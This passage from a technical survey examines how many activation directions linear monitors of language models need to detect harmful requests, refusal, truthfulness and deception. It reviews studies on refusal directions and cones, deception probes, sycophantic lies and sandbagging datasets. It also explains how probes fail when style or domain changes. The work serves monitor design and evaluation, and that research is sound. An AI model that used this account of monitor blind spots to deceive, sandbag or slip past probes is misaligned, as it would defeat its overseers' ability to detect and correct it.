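3. Replace each p-value with the largest one so far.
4. Stop at the first pair that is not significant, and set r to the number of pairs before it.

In simulations with 100 examples and no real relationship between the 16 variables on one side and the 20 on the other, a test at the 5% level should find two or more pairs in 0.25% of datasets. The stepwise test matched that rate, whereas the simple shuffle with the same stopping rule found two or more pairs in 3.4%. The error was even larger when Winkler and colleagues left out the directions that belong to no pair, and the first correlation came out significant in 91% of datasets. This mistake would be easy to make with 100 components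 and twelve labels, because 88 activation directions belong to no pair.

Regressing out a nuisance variable, such as response length, can also cause false positives, because the residuals are no longer interchangeable. Winkler and colleagues therefore transform the residuals into a smaller set of interchangeable values before shuffling.

A permutation test also makes it clear when rank(X) = n, because the model then fits every shuffle of the labels as perfectly as the original order, and the p-value is 1. For 0/1 labels, this makes the stepwise test, applied after reduction to principal components, a safer way to count directions than a threshold that assumes equal noise. Cross-validation is more direct when the aim is accuracy.

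### Detectable directions and the model's directions

All these rules estimate how many directions a given dataset can reveal. The true singular value of a direction grows as √n, while the noise level stays the same once n is larger than the number of dimensions. With 5,000 examples and 100 components, a direction that predicts 1% of the variance of a label combination has a fitted singular value of about 12σ, below the 15σ threshold. With 20,000 examples from the same language model, the value is about 17σ, so the Rank Selection Criterion keeps the direction.

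Bunea and colleagues define the effective rank as the number of true singular values above the threshold. In their example, a coefficient matrix has rank 100 but only three large singular values, so the useful answer is 3. Leaving out weak directions can be right for a monitor even if the model uses them. With 5,000 examples, the 1% direction would contribute about 0.01σ² per example but add 0.022σ² of estimation error. With 20,000 examples, the added error falls to 0.0056σ², and the direction becomes worth including.

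A builder can check how much the selected rank depends on sample size by repeating the selection on a quarter, a half and all of the examples. If the rank is still rising at the full sample, it is best treated as a lower bound on the number of directions that predict these labels. If it levels off, the labels may still be limiting it. The selected rank can also exceed the number of directions the model uses for the property, because the selection rules also count incidental features.

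## How many dimensions refusal and harmful intent occupy

Estimates of how many directions language models use for refusal and for harmful intent include one, five and ten. These estimates come from three kinds of test. A steering test changes a model's activations along a direction and checks whether the model then refuses more or less often. A similarity test fits a direction for each kind of refusal or harm and compares the angles between them. A detection test measures how well a monitor separates new harmful requests from new harmless ones, which is closest to what someone building a monitor needs to know.

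### From one refusal direction to a cone

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and found one that passed the steering test. Many later papers therefore refer to "the refusal direction". The test shows that one direction is enough to change the behaviour, but not whether other directions would also change it. Because the direction was computed by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, it may encode harm as much as refusal.

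Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more directions that pass the steering test. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole cones of them. A cone of dimension N contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where the vectors bᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The weights cannot be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would weaken refusal. A cone is therefore much smaller than the subspace around it. With five dimensions it contains only 1/32 of the subspace's directions, since all five weights need the right sign.

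Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but this count is not exact. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest had less effect in higher-dimensional cones, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four. They also optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, and they say they cannot rule out other regions that influence refusal. The result is best read as a lower bound on the number of directions that can influence refusal, not as a count of the directions that separate refused requests from answered ones in ordinary use.

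Directions at right angles need not be independent. If r and v are orthogonal and v has length 1, removing an activation's component along v leaves its inner product with r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x.

Removing one of two orthogonal directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged only within that layer, because later layers compute new values from the changed activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged in every layer. (The cosine is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) They found several directions that come close to meeting this stricter condition,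 though each new one tended to have less effect on refusal.

Neither property guarantees that two directions give a monitor separate evidence. The scores r·x and v·x have covariance rᵀΣ_X v, which can be large even when r and v are orthogonal. To find out whether a second direction adds information, a builder should therefore check the correlation between the scores, as canonical correlation analysis does, as well as the angle between the directions.

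### Eleven kinds of refusal

A chat model may refuse a request because the request is dangerous, because the model cannot open an attachment, or because the question leaves out something essential. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) fitted a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 requests that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions fitted to separate samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.98. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing capabilities and unclear requests.

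In the steering test, however, the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a warning about safety or a reminder that the model is a text-based AI. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, plus features specific to a style or subject. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

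The cosines alone are weaker evidence for a common core than they may seem. Ten of the 11 directions use harmless requests from the same pool. Suppose the mean of the harmless requests lies at distance L from some central point, and the mean of each kind of refusal lies at distance s from it, all in mutually orthogonal directions. The vectors from the harmless mean to any two kinds then have inner product L² and squared length L² + s², so their cosine is

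L²/(L² + s²).

If L = s, all the groups are equally far apart and the cosine is exactly 0.5, even though nothing distinguishes the harmless group from the others. The case for a common core therefore depends mainly on the steering test.

The number of directions counted also depends heavily on the threshold when their cosines are 0.5. If 11 directions of equal length all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them and accounts for 55% of their total squared length. A researcher could therefore report one shared direction, while a researcher who set the threshold at 95% would report ten.

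### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Comparing probes for different kinds of harm gave a much lower count. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for one kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. They stacked the 55 weight vectors in a matrix and defined its effective rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up a given share of the sum of all the squared singular values. With the share set at 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors have equal lengths and every pair has the same cosine similarity, this requires a cosine similarity of at least about 0.95.

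The difference from the refusal study may come largely from the harmless examples. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.95 requires the harmless mean to be about 4.4 times as far from the centre as the mean for each kind of harm. This is only a rough guide to trained probes, because the formula describes differences of means. Shah and colleagues compared ten prompts for each kind of harm with ten from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Anything that distinguishes the harmful dataset from Alpaca, including its wording, pulls all 55 probes in the same direction. Harmless questions about weapons or taxes would have been a harder comparison and might have given a higher rank.

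Two further results are evidence against treating harm as one-dimensional. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained new probes, which were still highly accurate. When they combined the original probes and tested them on a different set of harmful requests and on school mathematics problems, mean accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which follows the training of the open model Olmo 3 7B, reports that kinds of harm share a structured space rather than converging to one direction.

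The low rank still suggests that a builder can use one direction as a general alarm for the kinds of harm in the training data. Telling employment scams from racial hate takes more than that direction, because that information lies in the remaining 5% or less.

### One direction for detecting harmful requests

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested single-direction monitors on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each direction was fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The test data included three sources absent from the fitting data, one of them a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Directions optimised to rank harmful requests above harmless ones had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. The plain difference of means had almost the same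 AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6% at that rate. The two directions were on average 9° apart, so a small error in direction can substantially reduce detection at a strict threshold.

The choice of tokens changed the direction far more. In four chat models, a direction fitted to the maximum over the request's tokens was about 73° from one fitted to the last token of the formatted prompt. Each direction still had an AUROC above 0.9 on activations pooled the other way. As with gender in BERT, very different directions can each carry most of the information about a label, so the 73° angle does not prove that a model has two separate representations of harm.

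Llorente-Saguer also removed the difference of means and fitted a new direction to the remaining activations. The AUROC fell to 0.598 when pooling by the maximum over tokens and to 0.780 when using the last token. He takes this as evidence that each pooling method concentrates the signal along one direction. Some of the drop follows from the LEACE theorem, because removing the difference of means makes the class means coincide on the fitting data. Shah and colleagues instead removed the weight vectors of trained probes, which can leave much of the mean difference in place. Their more accurate second probes therefore do not contradict this result.

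Even when one direction is enough for a model, each version of that model may need its own. In Gemma-3, the harm direction of the chat version was 73° from that of the base version. When applied to the chat version, the base version's direction caught 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the chat version. The study covers only single requests in plain English, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or disguised requests.

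### A ten-dimensional subspace for several languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) built a ten-dimensional monitor in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They computed a difference-of-means direction for harmful requests in each of ten widely used languages, took the subspace spanned by these directions, and trained a logistic regression on the ten coordinates in that subspace. They tested it on requests in six languages with little training data, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. Ten directions can span at most ten dimensions, so the monitor's dimensionality comes from the choice of languages and was not measured from the model.

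As a control, Aziz and colleagues used one random direction and set its threshold with the same examples from the target language. The subspace did better in all three models whenever any of these examples were available, so the gain did not come from adjusting the threshold alone. Because the control had only one dimension, the result does not show that ten are necessary. Ten random directions would have been a closer comparison. On two other safety benchmarks, a single harm direction was the best classifier for two of the three models after calibration with minimal data.

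### Why one, five and ten need not conflict

These dimension counts measure different things. The five dimensions of a refusal cone are directions along which changing the activations affects the model's behaviour. The effective rank of 1 describes how similar 55 probes are to each other. The multilingual monitor takes a ten-dimensional input (k = 10), but its logistic regression has one output, so it still scores activations along one direction.

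One direction can even cover a five-dimensional cone. Let w = (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5, and take any vector in the cone with length 1. Its inner product with w is

(λ₁ + … + λ₅)/√5 ≥ 1/√5 ≈ 0.45,

because non-negative weights whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at least 1. If refusal shifts activations along any direction in the cone, the score w·x therefore rises. The shift is hardest to detect when it follows a single bᵢ, since only 45% of its length then counts towards the score. A monitor with five outputs could recover the rest, but only with labels that distinguish the five directions, and a steering test provides none.

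### A second direction for agents

Some harms appear to need their own direction. An AI agent that uses tools can cause damage without any harmful text, for example by making a payment when the user only asked it to review an invoice. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared such unsafe tool use with harmful content, using matched pairs of agent records. The two records in each tool-use pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the description of the tool.

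The directions for the two risks had cosines near zero with each other in most layers of both models. Directions fitted to separate halves of the data for the same risk had cosines of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other, so unstable estimates don't explain the low cosines between risks. On held-out pairs, the tool-use direction ranked the unsafe record above the safe one in up to 98% of cases. Each direction was less accurate on the other risk's pairs than on its own.

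A single linear monitor can give weight to both directions, as Jiao and Anderson point out, but combining them makes each risk harder to detect. Suppose each risk shifts its own score by three standard deviations, and the two scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor for one risk catches 75% of its cases. A monitor that uses the sum of both scores catches only 42% of either risk's cases, because the second score adds noise. Two separate alarms, each with a 0.5% false-positive rate, catch about 67%. In this example, r = 2 is therefore the better choice if the training data have labels for both risks.

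### Harmful is not the same as refused

Researchers compute most refusal directions from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" always coincide in this data. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared harmful and harmless requests, both refused and answered, at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, requests clustered by whether they were harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model refused them. A monitor trained on refusals at the later token will therefore tend to miss harmful requests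 that the model is about to answer, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

Joad and colleagues measured the same separation as an angle. The usual direction runs from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones. Its cosine with the direction from answered to refused harmless requests was only about 0.10. The cosine was 0.39 with another dataset as the reference, so the exact angle depends on the data. They used activations from near the end of the prompt, which suggests that choosing a late token is not enough to separate refusal from harm.

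In the multilingual study, refusals of harmful requests, averaged over three models, fell from 87.9% in the ten widely used languages to 43.9% in the six with little training data. A monitor that predicted refusal perfectly would miss 56% of harmful requests in those six languages. The harm direction from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests there, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the languages tested. Scores for harmful requests were lower, however, so the same direction needed a different threshold. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer found that the AUROC for harmful intent stayed within 0.003 of the original in versions of chat models from which other developers had removed refusal.

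In a post also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that refusal directions are fairly consistent across risk categories, while harmfulness directions vary more. The consistency of refusal directions fits the safety cluster in the refusal study. The variation in harmfulness directions is hard to reconcile with an effective rank of 1 for 55 kinds of harm, unless the low rank is largely due to the shared harmless examples.

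### What a builder may assume about k and r

The evidence supports different starting values of r for different tasks:

| What the monitor should flag | Starting rank r | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful request in a chat | 1 | Firm for plain English requests, from detection tests on 12 small models |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 1 | Moderate, from steering and similarity tests |
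| Any refusal, including inability and unclear requests | 2, with a label for each cluster | Tentative, from similarity in one model |
| Harmful content and unsafe tool use by agents | 2, with a label for each risk | Moderate, from similarity and ranking of matched pairs |
| The specific kind of harm | Chosen by cross-validation, up to the number of labels | Weak, because the similarity tests disagree |

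Harm and refusal always need separate labels. To catch harmful requests, a builder should label each request as harmful or harmless, regardless of how the model responded.

Much less is known about k, the number of principal components, because none of these studies varied it. Llorente-Saguer kept all the dimensions and obtained good results from 200 examples, so a builder who uses the difference of means or strong shrinkage may not need to reduce the activations. One component is almost certainly too few. In Llorente-Saguer's 12 models, the harm direction was on average 82° from the first principal component of harmless requests, so that component holds only about 2% of the direction's squared length. For refusal, k had little effect on accuracy in small models, which makes a few dozen components a reasonable first choice, but that result doesn't show how k affects the share of cases caught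 at a 1% false-positive rate.

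## How many dimensions deception and truthfulness occupy

Published counts of the directions for truth and deception range from zero to nearly a hundred, a much wider range than for refusal or harmful intent. Much of this variation arises because the methods count different things. Labels also contribute, since a dataset of lies may record false statements, statements that the model represents as false, or an intent to mislead.

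### What each dataset labels

Most studies of truth label statements by whether they are true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and take the labels from reference data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have learned nothing about a statement. The claim that Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no basis for representing it as false. Such cases may be common in small models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 200 factual sentences, and it completed 32% of them correctly. That figure is a lower bound on the share of these facts the model knows, since it may know a fact and still continue the sentence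 differently.

To label a statement as one the model represents as false, researchers must separately find out what the model would otherwise answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) do this for sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They ask the model a science question once without context and once with a user who claims expertise and states an answer. They count the response as a lie if the model switches to the user's answer. Moustafa and colleagues apply the same principle in their harm-pressure tests, where the answers contradict a belief the model has already shown.

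A probe may still respond to the role a model is playing instead of the model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested whether probes track a model's default belief during role-play. One earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.982 on responses that Gemma 3 27B wrote itself, but only 0.201 on responses that the researchers supplied under a shared persona.

No dataset measures intent directly, so researchers use the instruction given to the model as a stand-in. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that this may not capture true deception. The main dataset in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) pairs factual questions with system prompts that ask for honest or false answers. According to a summary of Kumar's study by Paper Notes (2026), 29–41%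 of the "deceptive" labels are doubtful because the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. A probe can score well on such data, and on the training pairs for the strategic-deception probe, by detecting the instruction alone.

### Truth and polarity

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. To explain this failure, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a two-dimensional subspace that separates true from false statements in models including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, with 94% accuracy on simple statements. One dimension represents truth in general. The other represents truth with a sign that flips between affirmative and negated statements.

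The failure follows from simple algebra. Let t_A be the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Define

g = (t_A + t_N)/2 and p = (t_A − t_N)/2,

so that t_A = g + p and t_N = g − p. A monitor that uses w = t_A separates the means of true and false negated statements by

t_A·t_N = ‖g‖² − ‖p‖².

If p is longer than g, this is negative and the monitor ranks negated statements in reverse. Vicidomini observed this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, which makes p about 1.56 times as long as g if t_A and t_N have equal length.

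The general direction g had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements, so a rank-1 monitor can handle both polarities even if truth has a concept dimension of two. A difference-of-means monitor learns g if the training set has equal numbers of true and false statements of each polarity, because its direction is then the average of t_A and t_N. Adding negated statements to the training data solves the problem without a second output.

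The number of dimensions also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probe was nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and the affirmative probe also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a stage of the model's processing. A monitor that reads a later layer may hardly need to account for polarity, at least for simple facts. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, directions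 that separate true from false statements emerged only in later layers.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class of statements, neither true nor false, about invented things such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. They trained three linear probes on each of 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each probe separated one class from the other two.

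Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They measured the effective rank of the matrix containing both vectors, which is 1 for exact opposites and at most 2. The effective rank was 1.93 for their own method and 1.73 for a support vector machine. They conclude that truth and falsehood span a subspace instead of a single axis.

The design of the probes could produce this result on its own. Suppose true statements have their mean at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the third class at (0, h), with equal numbers of each. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites. But each probe contrasts one class with the other two, so the differences of means are

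- true against the rest: (1.5, −h/2)
- false against the rest: (−1.5, −h/2).

Their cosine is −0.8 for h = 1, and −0.5 when all three means are equally far apart. The study is therefore better evidence that statements about unknown things lie off the true–false axis than that truth and falsehood are asymmetric. The third direction may partly detect unfamiliar names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for further checks on whether invented entities are a good proxy for missing knowledge.

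A third class for invented statements is still useful in practice, because probes trained only on true and false statements often classified invented ones as true or false with high confidence. A monitor with three classes can use two directions, so it can label a claim as one the model has no basis for instead of flagging it as a lie.

### General, shared and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether different kinds of truth share a direction, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Their datasets cover definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, along with sycophantic lies and earlier deception benchmarks. In another dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements violate the user's expectation and count as lies.

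Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but were close to chance on sycophancy and on the inverted data, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This reversal is partly because the label "lie" means a true statement in one dataset and a false one in the others.

Ying and colleagues then trained one logistic regression on all the datasets, and it performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. Since it has a single output, the same direction separates the classes in every dataset, including those between which separate probes had failed to transfer.

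More specific directions exist alongside this general one. Ying and colleagues found them by using nullspace projection in stages, first on all domains together, then on groups of domains and finally on each domain alone. Directions from the first stage were accurate in every domain, while those from the last stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. The numbers of directions, such as five general ones and four for each domain, are settings of the procedure, not measurements of the model. In a separate test, they used LEACE to erase one kind of truth. New probes then transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others, which suggests that some directions are shared by only some of the domains.

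The ordinary cosine between two probe directions was a mediocre guide to transfer (R² = 0.56). Ying and colleagues found a much better one in

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This predicted the AUROC on the other dataset almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The formula gives the correlation between the two monitors' scores. It cannot forecast performance on an unlabelled kind of deception, because w_B has to be fitted to labelled examples of that kind.

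The arrangement also changes when developers turn a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC on sycophancy of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

### Does dimensionality depend on knowledge?

Vicidomini proposes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model does not know the facts. For each of 14 small models, Vicidomini took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's. The first singular vector of these differences serves as the truth axis, and labels are needed only to choose its sign. Vicidomini compared the axis's AUROC with that of a logistic probe trained on all dimensions, and interprets the gap as truth-related information that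 one axis cannot capture.

But the logistic probe also scores activations along one direction. The gap measures how much worse the direction of greatest variation performs than a trained direction, and it can arise without a second dimension.

The trend is also weak. Vicidomini states that within each model family the gap shrinks as the share of known facts grows. In Llama-3.2 the gap falls from 0.141 at 36% known facts to 0.118 at 42%, but in Granite it rises slightly, from 0.144 at 26% to 0.150 at 34%. The chat version of Gemma-2-2B completed fewer facts correctly than the base version (34% against 36%), yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). Across all 14 models, the correlation between known facts and gap is only about −0.08.

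Mixing different kinds of material had a larger effect. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap was 0.051 on 45 pairs of well-known facts and 0.062 on a set with many obscure ones. When Vicidomini added questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the gap rose to 0.203. An axis chosen for its variance performs worse when the material varies in several ways at once, which is likely in any broad deception dataset.

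The choice of token can hide the effect. Vicidomini read activations at the full stop after each sentence. Reading them at the last word instead reduced the average gap across six models from 0.094 to 0.016, because the axis could then pick up the identity of the answer word.

### Twenty to a hundred deception directions

Boxo and colleagues report the highest dimension counts for deception. They applied nullspace projection to Qwen models and to DeepSeek's reasoning-trained versions of them. Probe accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and after nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. They interpret the number of rounds as the number of directions that encode deception.

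However, as with gender in word embeddings, nullspace projection may take many rounds to remove a single mean difference. Suppose the means start three standard deviations apart, each round leaves 95% of the difference, and the classifier drops to chance when 0.3 standard deviations remain. This takes about 45 rounds, compared with about 24 if the means start one standard deviation apart. A model in which deception is easier to detect can therefore produce a higher count with the same number of directions. This fits the results of Boxo and colleagues, whose larger models had both more accurate probes and higher counts. The counts are thus weak evidence of how many outputs a monitor needs.

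Effective rank, a different measure, gives values from about 1 to over 200. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on wrong ones. The label records which copy produced the activation, so it does not concern intent. The effective rank, computed from the singular values of the pooled activations, fell to about 1.06 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but stayed between 60 and 234 in two Gemma-2 models. Effective rank counts directions along which activations vary for any reason, and a linear probe with one direction reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all four of these models. On paraphrased questions the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model, so the separation depended heavily on wording.

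### Kumar's pressure test

Kumar tested several explanations of deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A logistic regression on all dimensions had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on data like its training data. With only the first principal component, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80. Kumar reports that five or more components recover the signal. Paper Notes gives AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.990 for five components and at least 0.977 for ten. Kumar rejects the hypothesis that deception has a single direction because the result with one component was poor.

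This inference fails for the same reason as Vicidomini's, because the full probe and the probe on five components each use a single direction. The experiment shows that deception is not the direction of greatest variance. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal variance and means D standard deviations apart, the AUROC is

Φ(D/√2).

An AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80 then corresponds to a D of 0.4 to 1.2, and 0.998 to a D of 4.1. The first component therefore provides at most about 9% of the full direction's squared separation. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions also lay far from the first principal component and still worked well.

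Kumar also counted the significant components within each domain and found none. A linear probe still separates the same data almost perfectly, so deception does have a direction, but its signal is spread over components that are individually too weak to pass the test. Both results suggest that k = 1 is too low and that a k of about 10 may be enough on familiar data.

The study also rules out the possibility that the probes measure only the model's uncertainty about the next token. If they did, removing the part of their scores that this uncertainty predicts should have made them useless, but it lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

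The probes did much worse when the style of the text changed. Kumar used eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and Shakespearean English. According to Paper Notes, probes trained on neutral text had an average AUROC of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. The new probes had the same number of inputs and outputs as the old ones, so the improvement came entirely from the training data. Poor transfer to a new style therefore did not mean the style needed its own direction.

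### What failed transfer shows

Kumar's stronger evidence for several directions is that probes trained on one domain of deception failed on others. Kumar attributes this failure to geometry because choosing a better layer for the new domain did not help. The failed transfer shows that training on different domains yields different directions, but it doesn't rule out a single direction that works for all of them.

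Suppose two kinds of deception each shift activations four standard deviations away from those of the same honest responses, and activations vary equally in all directions. One monitor uses the direction of the first shift, and another uses the sum of both shifts.

| Cosine between the shifts | First monitor, AUROC on the second kind | Joint monitor, AUROC on either kind | Joint monitor, share caught at 1% false positives |
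|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.977 | 69% |
| −0.37 | 0.15 | 0.944 | 47% |

A single joint direction for two kinds of deception can have a high AUROC even when a monitor for the first kind ranks the second in reverse. With the same strict threshold for every monitor, however, the joint monitor catches only half as many cases as a separate monitor for each kind would.

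Real probes show reversals of this size. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* tested five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and found an average AUROC of 0.468 across 30 transfers between datasets, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 within datasets. Probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. The difference in format may explain some of this reversal, since the role-playing data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on the sandbagging data reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 even for the smallest model, which may also mean they relied on a shortcut.

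Training a probe on several kinds of deception together directly tests whether one direction suffices, and the joint probe of Ying and colleagues passed that test. Their data included insider trading, sandbagging and role-playing, and their main model was the same one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the strategic-deception probe for. So r = 1 is a reasonable starting point for a general deception alarm, provided the training set contains many kinds of deception. A higher rank is easier to justify when strict thresholds matter or, as Natarajan and colleagues propose, when the operator wants to target particular types.

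Adding directions to a monitor is unlikely to solve the problem of lie types missing from its training data. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes fine-tuning whole language models to report whether they had lied, using half of the lie types from 12 settings. These detectors have far more capacity than any linear monitor, but their AUROC was 0.95 on the lie types used in training and about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

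## Testing the chosen dimension on new kinds of data

With one binary label, the builder's main choice is the input dimension k, which they usually choose by cross-validation on random splits of one dataset. Like a permutation test, this guards against fitting noise, but not against fitting incidental features of the dataset, because the training and test splits share them.

### Why a random split chooses the wrong k

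Suppose the first 10 principal components of a deception dataset contain a real difference between deceptive and honest responses, with class means two standard deviations apart. The next 40 contain an incidental difference of √5 standard deviations, perhaps because the deceptive examples have longer prompts. The squared separation is then 4 with 10 components and 4 + 5 = 9 with 50. With unlimited data and equal variance in every direction, the AUROCs are:

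| | Held-out half of the same dataset | New data without the incidental difference | New data with the opposite incidental difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| k = 50 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The random split selects k = 50, and more examples of the same kind would only make that choice look safer. The larger monitor separates the classes by (4 + 5)/3 = 3 standard deviations on its original dataset. On new data, the separation is 4/3 if the incidental difference is missing and (4 − 5)/3 = −1/3 if it has the opposite sign. AUROC can therefore fall below 0.5 even when the model represents deception the same way in both datasets.

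The smaller k performs better here only because the real difference in this example is in the first components. In a real model, it may be in later ones.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much random splits overstate the performance of probes for malicious prompts. Its 18 datasets contain jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) and harmless text. In five-fold cross-validation with random splits, the AUROC was at least 0.996 for all four language models. When one dataset was held out at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, and 0.845 and 0.829 for two small Qwen models.

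A logistic regression on the Llama activations identified a prompt's dataset correctly in 89.1% of cases. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the held-out tests contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets reveals the label. But this can't fully explain the gap, because Fomin still found one of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

A random split can also give a builder almost no basis for choosing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) used a held-out fifth of the training data to choose each probe's layer, but scores there were near 1.0 at most layers. It therefore chose the layer closest to the middle of the model among those scoring within 0.005 of the best. Values of k can tie in the same way and still perform very differently on new data.

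### Holding out whole domains

The alternative is to split the data by domain, meaning a set of examples that share an origin, such as one dataset, scenario or application:

1. Sort the examples into domains. Keep paired responses, rewrites of the same prompt and near-duplicates together. A domain needs both positive and negative examples, or it has no AUROC of its own.
2. Set a few domains aside for the final test.
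3. Leave out one of the remaining domains. On the others, compute the mean and spread for rescaling, find the principal components, fit a monitor for each k and set its threshold.
4. Apply these monitors unchanged to the omitted domain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every remaining domain. Choose the k with the best average result, or the best worst result if one blind spot would be very costly.
6. Refit with that k on all the domains used for the choice, set the threshold, and test once on the domains set aside.

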